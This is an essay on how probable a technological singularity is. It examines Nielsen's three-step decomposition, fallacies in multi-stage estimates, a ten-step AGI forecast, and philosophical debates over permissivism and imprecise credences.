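# How probable is a technological singularity? The range a reasonable person can defend, and why very low estimates need strong arguments

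## What is being predicted, and what a probability for it means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical sequence of events in which people build machines as intelligent as themselves, the machines rapidly improve until they far exceed human intelligence, and the world changes enormously as a result. The idea is more than sixty years old, and opinions on it still range from outright dismissal to expecting it within a few years. Some of that disagreement is about what will happen, and some arises because writers use the word "singularity" for different events.

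### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

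The argument relies heavily on its definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual must also beat them at designing machines. But the definition leaves open how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build. If each machine improved on the last by less and less, there would be no explosion. The definition also leaves open how anyone would get from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one, and Good had only a rough guess about that. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it seemed "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He thought it more probable than not that this would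 all happen in the twentieth century, but it did not.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its present name. John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge (1993) points out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge meant the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours. He argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster than ours would outpace us in the same way that we outpace natural selection, and they would speed up the creation of still more intelligent minds.

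Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also thought a singularity might never happen if a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and no runaway growth in intelligence would follow. But if a singularity was possible at all, he thought competition between countries and companies would bring it about whatever laws anyone passed.

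### Steps A, B and C

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post of 2011, broke Vinge's story into events that a person can consider one at a time:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence, within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon become far more intelligent than human beings.
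- C: this causes an enormous transformation of the world.

B cannot happen without A, and Nielsen's C cannot happen without B. The intelligence explosion is step B alone. The singularity is all three steps, so it is complete only when C happens.

This version is narrower than Vinge's, which allowed for superhuman intelligence from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Breeding a race of geniuses might count as a singularity for Vinge, but it would not bring about step A. The chain also excludes a transformation by machines that never get beyond human level. One of Nielsen's readers argued that intelligent software might remake the economy without becoming smarter than its makers, because it needs no schooling, anyone can copy it, and it can run fast. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable, but it would not be a singularity in his sense.

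As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and all of it for some top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). AI also does a growing share of the laboratories' research, but Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

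### Other events that people call by the same name

Human-level AI is only step A. If a laboratory built a machine that could do everything a good engineer does, but its successors stayed at about that level for fifty years, step A would have happened without a singularity. A forecast of human-level AI by some date therefore covers only the first step, and a person can be nearly sure of that step and still doubt the rest.

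The mathematical sense of "singularity" causes a different confusion, because it can mean a curve that climbs past every finite height before some finite date. Suppose the speed of computers doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. By the end of the fourth year it has passed every finite speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this the very strict sense of the term and noted that the laws of physics as we know them rule it out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, was not sure that anyone working on the subject expects a real infinity, and showed that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. The objection that nothing in a finite world grows forever is correct, but steps A, B and C require only that machines go far past human ability before growth levels off. Chalmers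 thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit of what physics allows.

Fast economic growth is also different from a singularity. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year is about 17 times larger after thirty years, and in principle people could achieve that with ordinary machines and their own intelligence. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it technical progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches".

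Human extinction is a separate prediction from a singularity, though Vinge listed it as one possible outcome. Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion might bring the end of the human race, but also a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. Someone who expects superhuman machines to treat people well can consistently give the singularity a probability of 60 percent and extinction by AI a probability of 1 percent. Extinction could also happen without AI. A nuclear war or an asteroid could prevent step A, and Nielsen counted such disasters among the reasons to give A a lower probability.

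Even people who have the right event in mind can mean different things by it. Nielsen had originally written, following Vinge, that the world would become "utterly unrecognizable". A reader named Tim Tyler took this literally. He pointed out that the continents would still be there, so anyone could recognise the planet, and he was comfortable giving only very low probabilities. Nielsen conceded that the phrase was too vague and that it might be better to drop it. Two people could both see a 20 percent chance that superhuman machines will remake work, medicine and war within the century, and a 1 percent chance that the machines will leave nothing a person of today would recognise. If asked how probable the singularity is, one may answer 20 percent and the other 1 percent, even though their forecasts are the same.

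### Putting a number on a belief

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Chalmers, for instance, put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". One way to interpret a credence is as a fair price for a bet. If your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2, then 20 cents is a fair price to you for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Odds express a credence as the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, and a credence of 0.002 is odds of 1 to 499.

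A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. A fair die shows a six one time in six, but if you already know that the number is even, the probability of a six rises to one in three. The probability of B given A, written p(B|A), is the chance of rapid self-improvement in a world that already has human-level AI. Because each of Nielsen's steps requires the one before it, the probability of the whole chain is a product:

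p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

A person who gives 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B given A, and 0.5 to C given B has a credence of 0.1 in the singularity.

Splitting the probability up like this also shows disagreements that the total hides. Suppose one person thinks human-level AI is very unlikely this century (0.1) but is confident that an explosion would follow it (0.9). A second person thinks human-level AI is nearly certain (0.9) but that an explosion after it is unlikely (0.1). Both have a credence of 0.09 in step B. If a laboratory then builds human-level AI, the first person's credence in an explosion rises to 0.9, while the second person's rises only to 0.1.

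A prior is the credence a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. Good held that a rational person uses priors in every practical inference. Few statisticians accepted this view in 1950, and it was still a minority view when he wrote. A prior can be very small, but if it is exactly zero, no evidence can raise it. According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because with a prior of zero, even God's appearance could not have changed his mind.

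When new evidence arrives, the new odds of a claim are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (Good's "weight of evidence" is the logarithm of this factor.) For example, Fortune (2026) reported in June that more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase comes from its own model, Claude. Someone might judge that a figure like that had a 90 percent chance of appearing by now if an intelligence explosion is coming within decades, and a 30 percent chance if none is coming, since AI could become good at routine programming and then get stuck on research. The Bayes factor is 90 divided by 30, or 3. If this person started with a credence of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, the new odds are 3 to 9 and the new credence is 0.25. A sceptic who thinks AI would be writing most of the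 code by now in either case has a Bayes factor of 1 and stays at 0.1. Both accept the report, but they disagree about how surprising it would be if no explosion were coming.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. Most people do worse than that when they feel sure. Nielsen cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100 percent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. The singularity will happen at most once, so we can check a forecaster's calibration only on other questions, and how far that record carries over to a question this strange is a matter of judgement.

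### What a person commits to by calling it nonsense

Some people object to giving the singularity any probability. One of Nielsen's readers wrote that it might happen, but that doing so was "extremely premature". Nielsen answered that anyone who gives an opinion on whether it will happen has already said something about its probability, and that a person who says "It's all nonsense" is asserting a very low one. This seems right. People don't call a 30 percent chance of rain nonsense, and someone who called the singularity nonsense but then gave it a one in five chance would have to take the word back.

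The reply does not apply to people who say they have no idea how probable the singularity is. They have not given it a low probability, but for the same reason they cannot ridicule it or plan as if it will not happen.

"Nonsense" can also mean meaningless rather than false. Another reader complained that we do not know what intelligence is and have no measure of it that works beyond the human range, so probabilities for the singularity are like estimates of how many angels can dance on the head of a pin. If that were true, step B would describe no event, and there would be nothing to have a credence in. Chalmers granted that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, and for the argument he measured it wholly by behaviour. The question is then whether machines will outdo people at science, engineering and the design of better machines, and whether the world will change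 enormously when they do. A person who is confident that none of this will happen has a low credence in it, whatever they think of the word "intelligence". Nielsen wrote his post largely to find out whether anyone could justify a credence that low, and he concluded that a reasonable person could put the probability of a singularity within a century anywhere from 0.2 to about 70 percent.

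## Nielsen's estimate: between 0.2 and 70 percent within a century

Nielsen asked what lowest and highest probabilities a reasonable person could defend for each of the three steps, then multiplied the low numbers together and the high numbers together. He wanted to find how far apart a sceptic and an enthusiast could end up if both admitted how little anyone knows about brains and machine intelligence, not to give his own estimate.

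### The product and its bounds

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. p(B|A) is the probability that A and B both happen, divided by the probability of A, so the probability that both happen is p(B|A) × p(A). Because B cannot happen without A, this is also the probability of B, so p(B) = p(B|A) × p(A). By the same reasoning, p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B). Substituting for p(B) gives the formula, p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A).

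This is certain if C requires B and B requires A. B does require A, since a machine far more intelligent than people is also at least as intelligent as people. C requires B only because of how Nielsen defines the singularity, and that condition causes some problems later. The hundred-year limit applies to the whole chain, so p(B|A) has to allow for a late A. If people build the first human-level AI in year 98, only about two years remain for B and C.

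These are his ranges, with the products in the last row:

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

The widest range runs from 0.2 percent to a little over 70 percent, and a moderate person would estimate between about 1 and 50 percent. Nielsen considered both ends of the widest range extreme. To reach 0.2 percent, someone has to be about as sceptical as a reasonable person can be at every step, and Nielsen thought that position would take considerable effort to defend.

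For step A, Nielsen could imagine a sceptic choosing 0.2, but he could not take 0.01 seriously. Justifying a number that low would require some deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do, and he did not believe anyone had it. The known arguments against AI were not enough, because he thought most of their proponents, such as Roger Penrose, would admit that they only suspect some of the steps are correct. He rejected 0.99 for much the same reason. Intelligence might depend on some unknown physical effect that is extraordinarily hard to engineer. There is also at least a few percent chance that civilisation will suffer a major regression within a hundred years, since nearly all past civilisations lasted no more than a few centuries.

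His reasons for B are similar. An estimate much above 0.9 ignores the chance of a bottleneck that nobody understands yet, and one much below 0.1 requires a deep insight into why machines could not bootstrap themselves. All these limits rest on the finding that people who feel certain are often wrong, for which he cited the spelling experiment.

Nielsen gave no reasons in the post for his bounds on C. When a reader asked for some, he passed on two arguments he had heard from sceptics: that self-improved machines might take no interest in us, and that faster theoretical discovery might change little if something else is limiting civilisation's progress. He found neither especially compelling. He had been tempted to raise the lower bound for C to 0.5, which would raise the bottom of the whole range from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, and said he would not quibble much with that change.

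The range also depends on what C means. In a later comment, Nielsen said that C was about machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings on Earth. If that is all C means, B practically guarantees it, so p(C|B) would be close to 1 and the range would run from about 1 to 81 percent. The figures of 0.2 and 70 percent make sense only if C also requires the world to change enormously.

Other definitions matter just as much. In a separate online discussion of the post, one person took "far more intelligent" to mean a thousand times more and gave A a probability of 0.7, assuming that civilisation does not collapse. They gave B a probability of 0.2 if "quickly" means within five years, but 0.8 if it means within thirty. They gave C less than 0.1, while Nielsen considered 0.2 the reasonable minimum. Multiplying the three probabilities gives at most 1.4 percent for the five-year definition and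 5.6 percent for the thirty-year one. Both results can be well inside Nielsen's overall range even though C is below his minimum, so his limits on the single steps are more restrictive than his limits on the total.

### Cutting the chain into more steps

The first person to comment on the post thought the calculation was a trick. If you decide in advance that every reasonable probability lies between 1/5 and 4/5, the product of three of them has to lie between 1/125 and 64/125, whatever the subject is. Nielsen replied that he had not said this, and that he could easily find events for which he would accept more extreme probabilities. A second anonymous reader developed the complaint into a good objection.

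If you split each of the three steps into two and give each of the six new steps a floor of 0.1, the floor for the singularity falls from 0.002 to 0.1^6, or one in a million, though nothing about AI has changed. If you instead merge A and B into a single step, "superhuman AI within a hundred years", with a floor of 0.1, the floor for the singularity rises to 0.02. If you treat the singularity as a single step, its floor is 0.1. The same rule for choosing reasonable numbers gives floors between one in ten and one in a million, depending on how many steps you divide the event into.

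Nielsen first answered that adding a step changes nothing, because if a step B′ comes between B and C, p(C|B) equals p(C|B′) × p(B′|B). This is true of the probabilities, but the reader was objecting to how they were chosen. Someone who gives each half of p(C|B) a range of 0.2 to 0.9 gets 0.04 to 0.81 for the two together, instead of Nielsen's 0.2 to 0.9. To keep the same floor, the parts need higher floors. The reader calculated that if step A's floor of 0.1 comes from three equally likely parts, each part needs a floor of about 0.46.

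The reader then suggested that after people build human-level machines, they might still restrict them so heavily that their intelligence has no effect. Nielsen imagined four further conditions of this kind, each with a probability of 0.5. Together they cut the probability of A to a sixteenth, so anyone who accepts them is more than 93 percent sure that people would keep such machines restricted. He thought this was absurd, because almost no important technology has stayed restricted for long. The closest case he knew of was RSA encryption, and even that was shared among several intelligence agencies. The reader pointed out that restriction has mostly worked for nuclear weapons, but agreed that it is unlikely to work for most technology.

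The reader's next attempt had eight main steps, each to be completed within a hundred years:

1. No catastrophe destroys the industrial base.
2. Someone invents software that could produce human-level intelligence on a powerful enough computer.
3. Someone builds the computer.
4. Someone with access to both has the permission and the motivation to put them together.
5. They let the system run long enough to reach human level.
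6. The system discovers, or someone tells it, a way to keep increasing its own intelligence.
7. It does so on a large enough scale to become far more intelligent than people.
8. It uses this intelligence to transform the world.

A half-step between the fourth and the fifth was that copyright and licensing rules do not stop the system from rewriting itself. As a precedent for the fourth step, the reader cited the ancient Greeks, who had a steam engine and, in the reader's view, everything else they needed for a paddle steamer, but had no use for it.

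With a floor of 0.1 for each of the eight steps, the product is one in a hundred million. Nielsen pointed out that, between the second step and the fifth, the reader's method leaves a chance of well over 99 percent that nobody will ever run a working AI for long enough to matter, even after somebody has designed one. He did not believe that any reasonable person could argue for those odds. While writing the post, he had tried similar chains, including global disasters and a failure of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and could not get p(A) much below 0.1 without "a real stretch somewhere". The reader agreed that the combined number was absurd, but concluded that the original post was also invalid because it used the same method.

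Nielsen and the reader never settled the matter. I think the reader was right that 0.1 cannot be a general floor for the probability of any step that someone happens to list. I also think Nielsen had the right test for a chain of steps, which is to multiply the probabilities of a few neighbouring steps and ask whether you believe the result.

Nielsen's own floor does not do very well on that test. A sceptic who gives 0.1 to A and 0.1 to B given A has a credence of 0.01 in superhuman AI within a century. This person is 99 percent sure that it will not happen, which is the degree of confidence Nielsen would not accept about step A without a deep insight. If he would not accept it about A and B together either, the floor has to be higher than 0.2 percent. He could fairly reply that B is easier to doubt because it is a much stronger claim than A, but then the sceptic's low number depends on the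 strength of the claim and not on the number of steps.

### Two opposite errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls one way that long chains can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists the stages that an event has to go through, gives each a middling probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50 percent. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump won the nomination.

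A surprising result does not prove that a forecast was bad, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low number might not have been crazy in August 2015, but he objects to how Silver treated the later stages. If Trump won the first four, he had to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chance at the fifth should have been a lot better than even. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities may not change their minds enough when they only imagine a success. They also tend to forget that an event can come about in more than one way. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the product, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

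According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online explainer, the fallacy is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The market's price for Trump implied about an 80 percent chance at the fifth stage and 90 percent at the sixth. Without a market to cite, anyone who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident, even though anything lower would have been an underestimate.

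Nielsen argued from overconfidence in the same way, so his numbers may be suspect too, though the error is limited because he uses only three steps. The fallacy makes products too low, so it does not support a sceptic who thinks his 0.2 percent floor is too high. It is more of a problem for his ceiling. If there were good evidence for a probability of 0.97 at every step, the product would be 0.91, but his cap of 0.9 per step limits it to 0.73.

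The opposite error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events on its own. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency, comparing the chance that Vice President Kamala Harris would become the next president with the chance that Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. The second makes a better story, but it cannot be more likely, because Biden's removal was only one of the ways she could have become president. Similarly, a detailed account of machines that redesign their own chips, cure cancer and then take over the economy may feel more convincing than the bare claim that someone will build human-level AI, even though it includes that claim and so cannot be more probable. Someone who gives the singularity a probability of 40 percent and human-level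 AI 30 percent has made this error, as the formula shows.

Writing out the steps therefore helps people avoid one error but makes the other more likely. Jeff Kaufman defended the practice in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky called his estimate of the chance that cryonics will work (freezing people when they die, in the hope of reviving them later) "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman points out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the final probability had been high enough. But he admits that it is very hard to imagine several successes in a row and fully account for what they would imply, and that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up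 to a 75 percent chance of failure.

Kaufman's best example in support of the method is the conversion funnel. If an online shop knows that 20 percent of visitors put something in their basket and half of those pay, it can expect 10 percent of visitors to buy. He reports that such estimates do much better than guessing the total directly. In a comment on Kaufman's Facebook post about Yudkowsky's argument, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used this method all the time. So it seems wrong to call the method itself a fallacy. But the shop can measure how many people with something in their basket go on to pay, because it has thousands of them. There are no such data on how often human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, so p(B|A) has to come from argument, and a mistake about one step is likely to be repeated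 in the next.

One of Nielsen's readers concluded that it would be better to ask people for the total probability directly, since a consistent bias in each step compounds with every multiplication. But a direct answer also has biases, including the conjunction fallacy. Doing both seems more useful. If your steps multiply to 0.5 percent but your direct answer is 10 percent, at least one of those numbers has to change, and you can go back through the steps to find the one you believe least.

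### A transformed world without an explosion

The formula leaves out every world in which C happens without B. One of Nielsen's readers had argued, as mentioned earlier, that machines of merely human intelligence could remake the economy because they are cheap to copy and can run fast. To include such worlds, the formula needs a second term:

p(transformed world) = p(transformed|B) × p(B) + p(transformed|not B) × p(not B)

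A person who assigns 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B given A and 0.5 to C given B has a credence of 0.1 in the singularity and 0.3 in human-level AI without an explosion. If there is an even chance that cheap copies of that AI would transform the world anyway, this adds 0.15, and the probability of a transformation by AI is 0.25.

The probability of a singularity is still 0.1, because a singularity by definition has to go through B. So this is no objection to Nielsen's use of the formula, but it affects which number people should use. A government that wants to know whether AI will upend the labour market this century should use the 0.25. For a person who defines the singularity by its effects on the world, the three-step product will be too low, perhaps by more than half.

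### A ten-step estimate of 0.4 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is probably the most detailed attempt to reach a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. They entered it in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. By "transformative" AGI (artificial general intelligence), they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, which they put at 25 dollars an hour. Each probability below is conditional on the steps before it.

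| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| A huge increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
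| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that ten steps are almost bound to produce a low number, and they tried to guard against it. They assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world did in 2023. Without that assumption, they would have put the chip step much lower than 46 percent. They also kept the steps general enough to cover many routes to the same result.

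The best objection from their readers was that several of the steps are not necessary. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and very intelligent software can make do with clumsy robots. One critic compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five random quantities, each following a bell curve, will be above its average. The chance is one half. Requiring each of the five to be above its own average gives 1/32, but the sum can be above average without that, because a high value for one quantity can compensate for a low value for another. Sanders answered that they had used conditional probabilities throughout, but this doesn't meet the objection. A conditional probability measures how likely the robots are once you have the algorithms, but if the algorithms are good enough, you may not need such good robots.

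Another critic noticed that the list includes events that could disrupt progress but none that could restore it. A race between governments could speed up research, an AI that is superhuman but too expensive for ordinary work could make the missing discoveries, or rapid growth could attract much more investment. The critic gave each of these a 5 percent chance of succeeding where the original steps had failed, kept all the other numbers, and got about 14 percent instead of 0.4. Even at 1 percent each, the total is over 3 percent. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such events and agreed that the result would be much higher. The original estimate is not a firm basis for saying "less than 1 percent", since adding three modest possibilities raises it thirtyfold.

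The 16 percent for running costs lowers the product more than any other number. It is based on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 computer operations per second, which would have cost something like a million dollars an hour on 2023 hardware. A critic replied that self-driving cars used about 10^14 operations per second. If driving uses even 1 percent of the brain, the estimate implies that a car should need at least ten thousand times as many. Sanders called this an excellent argument and thought that perhaps they should change their estimate, but he was reluctant because the cars still handled unfamiliar cities and rare situations badly. He also said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16 percent by 10 to 20 percentage points.

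### The ten steps in December 2026

About a sixth of the period has passed, and the first three steps now look very different. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that the algorithms for AGI did not yet exist. Today AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still cannot do everything, so the step is not complete, but a 60 percent chance of completing it by 2043 now looks too low.

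Sanders's case for the second step relied on tasks where practice is slow and mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars were taking longer to learn than teenagers, and he could not see how an AI would learn to teach swimming by trial and error on thousands of children. That problem remains for a lot of physical work, but it matters much less for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and run many attempts at once. Once one system has learned something, every copy has it too, whereas each new doctor must go through medical school.

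AI programming now clearly costs less than the starting point of a million dollars an hour. At that rate, one engineer's work would cost 2 billion dollars a year, which no company could pay, yet Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to be cheap at some tasks long before it was cheap at nearly all of them, so the step as they defined it is still unresolved.

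Robots are further behind. Humanoid robots are still mostly in trials, and nobody sells one that can do the work of a plumber or a nurse for 25 dollars an hour. The increase in chips and power is under way but unfinished. No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has stopped AI development since 2023. If the risk of derailment was spread evenly over the period, getting through the first sixth raises the combined probability of the last five steps only from 38 to about 44 percent.

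Suppose someone now gives the first three steps 90, 80 and 70 percent and leaves the other seven as they were. The product rises from 0.4 to about 5 percent. If this person also thinks that AI this good would help with the robots and the chips, and gives each 80 percent, the product rises to 12 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but none is outlandish, and together they raise the estimate by a factor of thirty.

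Even the original 0.4 percent was an estimate for transformative AGI by 2043, not for the singularity. Transformative AGI has to be cheap and do manual work, but steps A and B require neither. A machine that cost a thousand dollars an hour and had no body could still design better machines, and Sanders thought some kind of AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI. The deadline was also only twenty years away, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2100 a probability of 41 percent.

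## What makes a range of probabilities reasonable

Nielsen called everything from 0.2 percent to about 70 percent reasonable. He meant that different people may settle on different numbers within that range, since his sceptic and his enthusiast each assign a single number to every step. He did not mean that each person should hold the whole range because the evidence is too thin for a single number.

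### Whether two people can disagree and both be reasonable

The sceptic and the enthusiast could read all the same papers and still disagree about how probable a singularity is. According to the view that the philosopher Richard Feldman named "Uniqueness", a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim, so at least one of them is making a mistake. Roger White defended this view in an influential 2005 paper. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational answer.

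The best argument for permissivism is that Uniqueness requires implausible precision. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) considers the claim that there are more than three hundred elephants. If Uniqueness applies to credences, there is exactly one correct credence in this claim, down to the last decimal place, but no known principle of reasoning determines it. Rudolf Carnap tried to find such principles and failed. The same problem arises for plain beliefs. If you see enough ravens and they are all black, you can rationally believe that all ravens are black, but it is hard to see how rationality could set the required number at exactly 28.

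Permissivists also point to real disagreements, such as the one among palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, but these are weaker evidence. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, a survey of the debate, reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that when we call the palaeontologists reasonable, we may be judging only the people, and reasonable people sometimes hold an unreasonable belief. In AI forecasting, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how risky it will be. Some of these people could still be making mistakes.

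White's main argument for Uniqueness is that without it, our beliefs would be arbitrary. Suppose you have no evidence about a claim and randomly take one of two pills. One makes you believe the claim, and the other makes you believe its opposite. Once you remember how you got your belief, you should drop it, because it is no more likely to be true than its opposite. White argues that a permissivist is in the same position, because if you know the evidence allows both answers, you have no better reason for yours than the pill would have given you.

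Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that part of having a standard is thinking it leads to the truth more reliably than its rivals. A sceptic about the singularity might distrust long theoretical arguments, while an enthusiast might trust them more than the track record of past technologies. Each can admit that the other is rational and still expect to be right more often. Neither would take the pill, because it could leave them with a belief that is unjustified by their own standards.

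This explains why they don't have to give up their views, but only if each thinks the other's standards are worse. Smith describes two people whose methods have been equally reliable and who reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Neither has any reason to think their own method is the one that worked this time, so it seems that both should suspend judgement. Likewise, a sceptic who considers the enthusiast an equally good judge has a reason to raise the 0.2 percent, and the enthusiast has a reason to lower the 70 percent. The enthusiast's odds of 7 to 3 are also more than a thousand times the sceptic's odds of 1 to 499. A permissivist can accept that rational standards differ and still doubt that they differ by that much.

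Nielsen does not need permissivism, though. He counts people as reasonable if they admit how little anyone knows, and such people can hold different numbers even if the evidence doesn't support those numbers equally well. A defender of Uniqueness can agree that reasonable people may hold any credence from 0.2 to 70 percent, and add that only one of these numbers is right and nobody can yet show which. Under either view, people can't just pick whichever number in the range they like. Both views also apply to a fixed body of evidence, so a number that was reasonable in 2011 may not be reasonable now.

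### Whether one person should hold a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you had to give a probability that the next object will be toothpaste, 54 percent seems no better than 18 or 91. By contrast, if a biased coin has landed heads in 83 percent of thousands of tosses, the evidence supports a probability of about 83 percent that the next toss will land heads.

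When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, many philosophers think you should have an imprecise credence, such as the whole range from 10 to 80 percent. James Joyce, one of the main defenders of this view, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He represents a person's opinion as the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. On this view, the vagueness comes from the evidence, so a cleverer person with the same evidence would not have a more precise opinion.

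Elga objects that nobody can explain how a person with such a credence should act. Suppose that someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other, and you know about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it does not.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it does not.

If you take both bets, you are certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a sharp credence in rain would take at least one, because Bet A is worth taking if that credence is below 60 percent and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 percent. But if your credence is the whole range from 10 to 80 percent, Bet A is worth taking at some points in the range and not at others, so it seems that you may refuse it. The same is true of Bet B, so you could refuse both and miss out on a certain $5.

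You could avoid this by betting as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you, and evidence too vague for an exact credence should also be too vague for an exact price. You could instead let each choice narrow your range, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could adopt a rule that anyone who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B. Elga objects that Bet B pays the same for the same outcomes whether or not you were offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

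Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. The dispute is unresolved, but it doesn't affect Nielsen's range much. Elga points out that sharp credences are compatible with permissivism, because rational people could all have sharp credences that differ from one another. Nielsen's sceptic and enthusiast differ in this way.

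Adopting Nielsen's whole range as your own imprecise credence would be a bad idea, because such a vague opinion would give you almost no help with any decision. For example, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a singularity within the century would be worth somewhere between 20 cents and $70 to you, and you could equally well buy or refuse it at any price in between.

### Why 0.01 is a more confident claim than 0.1

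Nielsen considered a probability of 0.01 for step A overconfident but accepted 0.1. In an online discussion of his post, one person asked why an extreme probability should be a sign of overconfidence. They argued that confidence depends on the width of your error bars, which could be as wide around 0.01 as around 0.1.

Someone with a credence of 0.01 is 99 percent sure that the event will not happen, compared with 90 percent for someone with a credence of 0.1. Nielsen was writing about this kind of confidence about the outcome, whereas error bars measure how far your credence might move if you learned more. For example, you can be completely sure that a fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads and still have no idea how it will land.

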